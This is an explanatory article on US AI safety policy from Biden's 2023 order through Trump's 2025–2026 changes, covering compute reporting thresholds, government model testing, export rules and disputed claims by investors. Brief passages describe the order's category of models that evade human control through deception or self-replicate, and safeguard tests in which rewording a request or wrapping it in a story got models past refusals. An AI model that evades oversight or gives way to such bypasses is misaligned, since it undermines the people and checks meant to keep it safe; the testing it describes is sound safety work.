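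Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went ahead on 16 April and named Christiano head of AI safety, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reposted by Phib (2024). She also named Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on technology and human rights, so the leadership did not come from a single camp. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official defence that the appointees were "the best in their fields". Ars Technica found no NIST employee who had publicly announced plans to leave, and the department does not comment on staffing, so the reported revolt remains unconfirmed.

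### How the rules divided the work

Biden's 2023 order had more sections on present harms than on catastrophe, but its new duties for AI developers were in the section on safety and security.

| Part of the 2023 order | Main subjects | What Biden required |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | Weapons, hacking, infrastructure, AI-made content | Developers of the largest models must report to the government; agencies must write testing guidance. |
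| Section 6 | Job losses, surveillance at work | The Labor Department must publish principles for employers. |
| Section 7 | Discrimination in justice, benefits, hiring and housing | Agencies must coordinate enforcement of existing law and issue guidance. |
| Section 8 | Patients, consumers, passengers and students | The health department must set up a safety programme; independent regulators receive encouragement to act. |
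| Section 9 | Privacy | Agencies must review the personal data they buy. |
| Section 10 | The government's own use of AI | The budget office must write rules for agencies. |

The difference in force partly reflects the laws available to Biden. He could use the Defense Production Act on frontier developers, but no similar statute let him order every company to audit its hiring software for bias. Companies already had to obey civil rights and consumer protection laws, as Harris pointed out in London, so weaker new language did not leave them free to discriminate. The duty on frontier developers was not especially strict either, since it only required reporting.

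Buchanan has since said that the administration "focused on national security risks and safety risks", and that he would hesitate to go much further. This is a good description of the reporting rules, which he helped to shape and still defends, but it fits the rest of the record less well. The July 2023 commitments covered bias and discrimination, and Biden devoted several sections of the order to harms that had little to do with national security.

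Biden's officials dealt most firmly with present harms in the rules that the Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies on 28 March 2024. The rules required special care for "safety-impacting" uses of AI, such as controlling dams, power grids and vehicles, and for "rights-impacting" uses, such as facial recognition by police and decisions about benefits, jobs or housing. For both, agencies had to assess the likely effects, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to check for discrimination, consult the people affected, and offer human review of harmful decisions where practicable. An agency that had not complied by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

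"Safety" in these rules meant the safety of the government's own systems. An agency had to show that software running a dam was reliable, but the rules did not require anyone to check whether a public chatbot could help someone attack one. The rules applied to AI companies only as suppliers to the government, and they exempted national security systems, for which Biden issued separate instructions in the 2024 memorandum.

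## What did Biden's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum ask of frontier developers?

In the 2023 order, Biden required developers of the largest models to report to the government. In the 2024 memorandum, he asked them to let government testers examine new models before release, but they could refuse. Neither document required developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

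The order's legal category combined how developers build a model with what the model can do. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing pieces of the data instead of copying labels that people have written;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
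- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
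- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The list was open-ended, so a model that posed some other grave danger could also qualify. The weapons example covered only help to non-experts, so a model that merely saved time for experienced weapons scientists would have had to qualify under the general wording about serious risk. The minimum size excluded small models, however dangerous they were.

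The definition was hard to apply before training, because developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Biden wanted companies to report training runs they were still planning, so he added a second test based on the amount of computing the training would take.

### What developers had to report

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

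- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming carried out under guidance from NIST, and what they had done about any dangers.

Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: helping terrorists and other non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replicating. The July 2023 commitments listed much the same subjects, plus bias and discrimination. In effect, Biden attached a legal reporting duty to the promises most closely related to catastrophic risk.

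The 2023 order required developers to report test results but did not require them to run any tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model helped with bioweapons had no result to send. The order also did not specify what would happen if a result was alarming.

The 2023 order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Such a cluster is a group of linked machines that can train a model together. Officials could then know where someone might train a frontier model even if no developer had announced one.

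The Defense Production Act was the legal basis for these duties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how the Act applied when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models would be available to them, how reliable the models were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Finally, it raised the possibility that adversaries or terrorists would use a model to develop weapons.

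That order of argument probably reflects the statute more than officials' priorities, because BIS had to justify a safety measure under an Act about military supply. The justification is a little awkward, since officials can learn almost nothing from a bioweapons test about whether a missile maker can get the software it needs.

Biden used another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign developers who rent American computers. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. The cloud companies would also have to obtain the same information from foreign resellers of their services.

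### The thresholds

Biden's 2023 order had the Commerce Department set the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, and included thresholds to apply until it did. These thresholds were measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They covered operations on whole numbers as well as the operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that researchers usually count.

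| What the threshold covered | Level that triggered a report |
|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with fast internal links |

A common rule of thumb for language models shows what these numbers mean:

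training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model makes its prediction using about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens:

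6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out just above the line:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

A developer could also cross the threshold by training a model of the same size on more data, because the rule multiplies model size by the amount of training data. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold with about 42 trillion tokens.

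The biological threshold was far easier to reach. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on a trillion units of genetic sequence, would use 1.2 × 10²³ operations and exceed it. So would a model with five billion parameters trained on four trillion units, even though it is too small to meet the order's definition. Biden applied the interim thresholds to "any model" above them, so they did not quite match the definition.

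The cluster threshold follows from the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of it the same run would take 29 days. The threshold therefore covered sites that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

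### Is computing effort a good guide to danger?

The amount of computing used to train a model only indirectly measures what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training by training it further on specialised examples, giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI built its o1 model, released in 2024, to work through problems at length before answering. The threshold did not count computing done while a model was answering questions.

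It is also unclear how developers should count the compute they use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) accepts that research on how models improve with scale gives compute thresholds a scientific basis, but finds no settled answer to which activities should count. For example, a developer might or might not include an abandoned training run, or the compute a second model used to generate training data. The paper identified only two published sets of guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. BIS's proposed rule settled one small question by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have halved many developers' totals.

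The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test, and officials can compare it with the hardware the company owns. The thresholds also spare small companies, which can't afford that much computing. BIS later used the 10²⁶ line for export controls as well, and described training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Biden had also told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly to account for improving methods.

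In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms. It also said the computing threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". So the reporting duty, like the July 2023 commitments, was aimed mainly at the next generation of models.

BIS estimated that complying with its proposed rule would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one employee. An unnamed chief executive gave Buchanan a much lower figure, one day of one employee's time, but even eight weeks is very little for a company that can afford to train such a model.

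The practical case for a compute threshold is persuasive when it triggers a reporting duty, because catching a harmless model only creates some paperwork. The case would be much weaker if the threshold decided whether a company could release a model. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, and no adjustment to the compute count can rule that out, so someone has to test what the model can do.

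### The 2024 memorandum

Much of the memorandum Biden signed on 24 October 2024 concerns how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but one section sets out who in government would test private companies' models and what they would test for.

The AI Safety Institute became the companies' main point of contact, so that developers would not have to deal with each agency separately. According to the White House text, the institute would lead unclassified pre-release testing for risks involving hacking, biology, chemical weapons and autonomy. It could also examine risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment where appropriate. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two frontier models before release, "subject to private sector cooperation".

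If the institute or another agency decided that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Biden did not give the institute the power to delay a release. He asked it to report to him at least once a year on what its tests had found, whether companies' fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were good enough. Asking about the methods was sensible, because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe.

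Biden gave nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Testers need secret information to judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct. The department was to build facilities that could receive companies' models securely, run automated tests on them and let human experts try to extract dangerous information. It was to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Staff would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve its performance. Testing modified versions gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

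Biden gave the National Security Agency a similar assignment for classified tests of models' hacking ability. Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was less advanced, and Biden first asked officials for a plan. They had to make sure nobody would mistake the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. This is difficult because an experiment on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may look much like weapons research from outside.

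| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests of hacking ability | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of two frontier models; issue testing guidance for developers | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
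| Energy Department, Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Plan classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Send the president its first report on test results | 21 July 2025 |

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025. The memorandum remained in effect after Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, so it was up to his administration whether the agencies met the deadlines.

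### The first government tests

Voluntary testing had started before the memorandum. On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memorandums of understanding and not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service has since pointed out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

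The first published results concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as joint testing with Britain's AI Safety Institute, but the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, though only the American results on biology were published.

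The safeguard tests examined whether a user could get the model to answer requests it should refuse. A model may refuse a blunt question about weapons but answer when the user rewords it or puts it in a story. US AISI developed a language model to grade the answers automatically (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This lets testers try many more prompts than people could grade by hand, but the score then depends partly on how accurately the grading model works.

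The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the results alarming. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, it identified "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards, and emphasised how well the model did on biological research tasks once testers gave it specialist software. The safeguard result is the more direct evidence of danger, since skill at analysing genetic sequences is also useful in ordinary medicine. If users can get round a model's refusals, a developer cannot rely on those refusals to keep dangerous knowledge from the wrong people. The results became public on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

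In December the institutes published a second evaluation, which tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Software and AI development bears on autonomy because a model that can do AI research might help build more dangerous successors. The British team tested this ability by having o1 work as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools instead of answering a single question. The American team found that o1 solved more of a public set of hacking challenges than the earlier models they compared it with.

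The tests showed that companies would hand over unreleased models and that the government could examine them before release. But they covered two models from two companies. The work on Claude came before the memorandum, so only o1 could count towards the two tests Biden had asked for.

In November 2024, the institute also set up an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brought in specialists from departments including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, who had the weapons knowledge that NIST lacked. The taskforce had only two months to work before Biden left office.

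### The proposed reporting rule

The binding part of Biden's policy made less progress. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the largest models. The Defense Production Act generally keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned from them.

Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get another 14 days to complete an inadequate response and seven to clarify a point. A company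 with no further activity to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models above the lower threshold.

The six months' notice was perhaps the most useful part, because officials would hear about a model while its developer could still change its plans. BIS also wanted to drop the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, which would have covered developers who linked several sites, and to raise the minimum speed of the links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

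The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so the central duty in the 2023 order had been applied through only one survey.

### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, BIS issued a much more demanding rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended export controls on advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. BIS cited assessments by other parts of the government that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

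The control applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A developer would need a licence to send these weights to any other country. Gibson Dunn explains that BIS would generally approve exports to 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, and refuse them elsewhere. An exception let companies based in the United States or those allied countries keep weights in most other parts of the world without a licence if the storage was secure enough, but not in China, Russia, Iran or other countries that BIS considered a threat.

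The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, required companies to keep model weights on devices that no other organisation used and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface it had thoroughly reviewed. Unlike the July 2023 promise on weight security, the rule would have given outside assessors specific requirements to check, at least at the sites it covered.

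BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad using chips subject to American controls. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it or that every foreign developer would hear about it.

Published weights were exempt from the licence requirement. A developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful model privately to a Polish company, but could have posted the same model online without one. Closed models less powerful than the best published model were also exempt, which makes some sense because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Exempting published weights also makes sense if the main aim was to stop rival states from buying or stealing models that American companies wanted to keep secret. It is harder to reconcile with the fear of non-experts building weapons,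 because they can download published models too. In the 2023 order, Biden had only told the Commerce Department to seek views on the benefits and dangers of published weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the storage requirements. Before the May deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No developer had to apply for a licence under the rule's controls on model weights.

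## Did Biden officials privately plan to limit AI to a few companies?

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says senior Biden officials told him and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, in 2024 that only two or three companies would build AI, under government control, and that start-ups would have no place. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. Horowitz has given his own account of one part of the conversations, a remark about making areas of mathematics secret. No notes or recording of the conversations are public, and neither man has publicly said which official made the remarks. Biden's published policies did not limit the number of AI companies, so the claim rests largely on the two men's memories.

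### What the two investors have said

*Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) contains the first public version of this claim. In that episode of their own podcast, dated 16 July 2024, Horowitz and Andreessen compared the candidates' technology policies and endorsed Trump. They said they had met officials including Jeff Zients, Jake Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to extracts in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Horowitz complained that the White House thought start-ups would not be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". This was his summary of what officials believed, and it describes a prediction rather than a plan, since a company may be unable to build a large model even if nobody forbids it.

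Andreessen was harsher, saying the 2023 order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil exporters' cartel. But Fortune reported that he also wondered whether officials were acting from ignorance or "deliberately to put a cartel in place".

Andreessen had only asked about this before the election, but in November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had explained their plans to him. Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, an opinion column, quotes the interview at length. Andreessen repeated the claim in December to Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, and in January 2025 to Ross Douthat of the New York Times. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, quotes the main passage from December, and Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on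 how Silicon Valley culture is changing* quotes the one from January.

| Version | Who spoke | Number of companies | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, the investors' podcast | "The White House" | A few would be able to build big models | They would not be important |
| November 2024, with Rogan | "They", in meetings that spring | "A small number", then "two or three" | Nobody should start one; the government would not let them succeed |
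| December 2024, with Weiss | Biden officials, in Washington meetings | Two or three, protected from competition | They would not be "allowed to exist"; investors should not fund them |
| January 2025, with Douthat | "Very senior people in the White House", in May 2024 | Two or three, under direct control | There would be none |

The versions differ most on whether start-ups would fail or the government would forbid them. Andreessen told Rogan both, saying that there was "no way that they can succeed" and that officials would not permit it.

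Most of the wording is probably Andreessen's own. He summarized for Rogan what "they said". In the December version, officials promise to "basically wrap them in a government cocoon", and "basically" is more likely to be his word than theirs. The January interview has the officials' answer in quotation marks, but Andreessen was recalling it about eight months after the meeting.

His question in July is also hard to reconcile with what he said later. If officials had told him in May that they would allow only two or three companies, he had little reason to wonder in July whether they meant to create a cartel. The question could have been rhetorical, or he may not have wanted to disclose a private conversation yet. His stated reason for endorsing Trump also changed. In July he called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw", but he later told Rogan that after a meeting like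 that you "go endorse Donald Trump".

Andreessen had suspected something similar long before he went to Washington. Fortune (2023) quoted him in July 2023 as saying that large companies were lobbying for AI rules to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source software (code that anyone can use and change). The Free Press, which disclosed that he and his wife had invested in it, also reported that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. This doesn't make his account false, but he may have been quick to interpret what officials said as a threat.

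### The remark about physics

Andreessen has presented only the remark about physics as an exact quotation, introducing it in the July podcast with "This was verbatim". He and Horowitz had argued that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, could mean banning some kinds of mathematics. An official supposedly replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, could do so again, and "will classify any area of math" that seemed to be leading somewhere bad.

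By January 2025, Andreessen was describing the threat as conditional. He said he had asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, and officials had replied that they would classify mathematics or AI "if we need to".

Horowitz gave another version of the exchange in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He recalled telling one White House official that AI is math, so restricting models would mean outlawing some math. He said the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz did not mention a limit on the number of companies, though the interviewer had asked only about classification.

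If the later quotations are accurate, the July one is very unlikely to be verbatim. Still, both men have said for more than a year and a half that someone in the White House compared restricting AI with nuclear secrecy, and this is the best-supported part of their story. They disagree about whether the official said the government intended to restrict AI or only that it had the power to.

A president probably could not even have made private AI research secret without a new law from Congress. Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret even when a private researcher produces it, so the comparison has some historical basis, but no such law exists for AI. Horowitz also doubted that secrecy would work, since the Soviet Union had obtained the design of the atomic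 bomb despite it.

### Altman's denial and Buchanan's answer

Weiss asked Sam Altman about Andreessen's claim on the same podcast later in December 2024. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience. He doubted the administration was competent enough to arrange it.

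Altman's account doesn't cover the investors' meetings, so it can't show what officials told them. He also had reason to deny such a deal, because his company would have gained from it. But OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the two or three companies, and it would be odd for officials to tell two investors who opposed the plan but not a company the plan depended on.

Ben Buchanan was more cautious when asked about Andreessen's account on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025. He said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competition. He did not address the alleged remarks one by one. He defended the administration's record on competition, and said that the growing scale of AI models favoured large companies, a tendency the administration had tried to resist.

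A year later, in Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power* (2026), Buchanan said the government lacked the control over AI that it had had over earlier technologies, because private companies were developing it. He said he tried to avoid comparing AI with nuclear technology, though he did not always avoid analogies. These remarks fit poorly with a White House plan to repeat nuclear secrecy, but a colleague could have thought differently. No one else from the government's side appears to have publicly described the meetings.

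### How the claim compares with Biden's policies

Andreessen's "OPEC of AI" was a poor description of Biden's 2023 order itself. The order's reporting thresholds exempted almost every start-up, and companies above them only had to report to the government. The order also told agencies to promote competition in AI, including by addressing concentrated control of chips, computing power and data and by creating opportunities for small businesses.

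The strongest evidence against a settled plan is the Commerce Department's report on published model weights, which Biden had requested in the 2023 order and the department issued on 30 July 2024. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) sought public comments in February, so it was already working on the subject when the investors visited Washington in May.

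NTIA looked at marginal risk, the danger that published weights add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the same explanation is easy to find elsewhere. It adds more if users can remove the model's safeguards and get help they could not get elsewhere. Published weights also add risk because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

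NTIA weighed these dangers against the benefits for smaller companies, researchers and non-profits, which can build on a model they could never afford to train. It concluded that the evidence at that time did not justify restricting published weights, but it could not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was nearly the opposite of telling entrepreneurs that the days of releasing code on the internet were over.

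The diffusion rule of January 2025 gives Andreessen's claim some support. It placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which shows that Biden's officials were willing to regulate models themselves as well as their uses. But the rule did not limit how many companies could train such models.

Published documents cannot rule out the private plan for a second term that Andreessen described to Douthat. But the administration would have needed new legal powers and a lot of preparation to forbid AI start-ups. Trump's officials have controlled the agencies since January 2025 and have a strong political reason to expose such a plan, yet they have not released a draft of one.

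### A plan, a forecast or a misunderstanding?

In Andreessen's later versions, officials said "we will" and "there will be no start-ups". If they did say this, it is hard to read as anything but a plan. But the only evidence that they said it is his recollection, which became firmer after July 2024.

The officials may instead have been forecasting that few companies could afford to compete at the frontier. Horowitz described their view this way in July 2024, and it matches what Buchanan later said about scale. The view was common at the time. Horowitz thought it was wrong because officials had overlooked distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. His objection fits a forecast better than a ban, since distillation does not help a company that the government has forbidden to operate.

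A misunderstanding is also plausible. An official who said the rules would affect only a handful of companies might have meant to reassure the investors that the rules would not apply to start-ups. Altman used similar language in December, when he said safety rules should affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others". An investor who already suspected a cartel could have taken such a statement to mean that only those companies would be allowed to exist. The investors may also have misunderstood the physics remark, taking an official's answer to a question about what the government could do as a statement of what it would do.

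It seems most likely that officials made a forecast and the investors mistook it for a threat. This explanation fits the July podcast, Buchanan's answer and Biden's policies, and it doesn't require anyone to have invented the meetings. An official may also have spoken arrogantly enough to make the forecast sound like a threat.

### From Biden's order to Anthropic

The claim quickly became part of the case against the 2023 order. On the July podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the "dangerous executive order" and said they had confirmed it with Trump over dinner. Trump had already promised in December 2023, five months before their visit, to cancel the order, so their account cannot have given him the idea. But it gave a more alarming reason for repeal than the burden of filling in reports. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he did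 not mention the alleged plan in his orders.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, later made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported in October that he accused the company of "regulatory capture" (bending regulation to its own advantage) through "fearmongering". Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm had backed Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys", and Dario Amodei published a rebuttal. The next month Sacks appeared on a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), which the firm advertised as including a discussion of the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

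On 1 March 2026 Sacks shared a clip of Andreessen's December 2024 interview, called it true and said "those Biden AI staffers" had afterwards gone to Anthropic. Two days earlier, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, during a dispute over the company's limits on military use. MRC Free Speech America reported that the post drew nearly 60 million views.

Anthropic did hire Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra from the National Security Council and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Buchanan has also advised the company. But Sacks offered no new evidence about the meetings, and nobody has publicly identified the officials who allegedly made the remarks, so it is unclear whether they are the ones who joined Anthropic.

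Three months later, the Trump administration began restricting models itself. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to the two investors, accused them of staying silent while Trump did what they had said Biden would do, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models that June and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also quoted Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, as saying that developers needed what amounted to a licence and that nobody knew the requirements. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its plans during discussions with the administration, although Altman did not say how.

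Techdirt argued that the investors had really wanted access to the president. It relied mainly on Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, who said Silicon Valley had turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". But Calacanis was explaining other people's motives, and those motives would not show what officials said in May 2024.

In Horowitz's defence, he said in July 2024 that the government should regulate AI once real problems appeared, and by June 2026 models could do far more damage through hacking than two years earlier. That might justify some of Trump's restrictions, but it does not address Ball's complaint about unknown requirements. Andreessen had made a similar complaint to Rogan, saying "There's no rules" about Biden's treatment of technology companies that had lost their bank accounts.

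## What did the second Trump administration drop and keep in 2025?

In 2025 Trump ended the reporting requirement that Biden had placed on frontier developers, and his Commerce Department stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Although senior officials often spoke of AI safety with contempt that year, most of the voluntary arrangements survived, including the government's testing body, its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2024 memorandum.

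### The fate of Biden's policies

| Biden-era policy | What the Trump administration did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers' duty to report to the government | Ended it on 20 January |
| Proposed rule for quarterly reports | Froze it before it became final |
| Proposed rule on foreigners who rent American computers | Froze it before it became final |
| Diffusion rule | Stopped enforcing it in May and promised a formal repeal |
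| AI Safety Institute | Renamed it CAISI in June and changed its remit |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Left them in place |
| 2024 memorandum | Left it in force |
| Rules on agencies' own use of AI | Ordered a revision |

Trump revoked the 2023 order in section 2(ggg) of a longer order, according to the legal database CounselStack. The revocation immediately halted the duty to share safety test results, Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). On the same day, Trump froze new regulations across the government. The freeze also stopped the two reporting rules that Biden's officials had proposed but not finished, according to Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

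BIS had sent only one survey, so the main loss was the advance notice of large training runs that quarterly reports would have provided. The rule's opponents had a point about its breadth. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that BIS could have asked companies about subjects beyond those Biden had listed, giving it very flexible powers to collect information.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify actions that might conflict with that policy. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions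 where the law allowed. The order did not cancel all of Biden's work at once, and a safety measure could remain if officials thought it helped American dominance or at least did not get in the way.

Two days before most companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American firms and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It did not discuss model weights, although the law firm Steptoe pointed out that the rule would have imposed the first export controls on them. BIS was still interested in controlling the technology, since on the same day it warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

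The repeal then stalled. Pillsbury, another law firm, advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking whether it covered their chips and model weights. Pillsbury was discussing a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that a blanket refusal to enforce an export rule can itself count as a new rule that Congress can review. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

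The AI Safety Institute outlived the 2023 order because the Commerce Department had created it under its own long-standing powers. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had also supported a campaign to give it a basis in law, according to Robusto. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the 2023 order either. In September 2025 both companies described how the institute, by then called CAISI, had searched their systems for security flaws.

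The 2024 memorandum stayed in place until Trump replaced it in June 2026. Biden had commissioned it in the 2023 order, so Trump's review could have covered it, but the January order did not mention it. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, he kept two roles the memorandum had given it, serving as the companies' main point of contact and leading unclassified tests. It is harder to tell whether agencies did the rest of what Biden had asked, since much of that work was classified.

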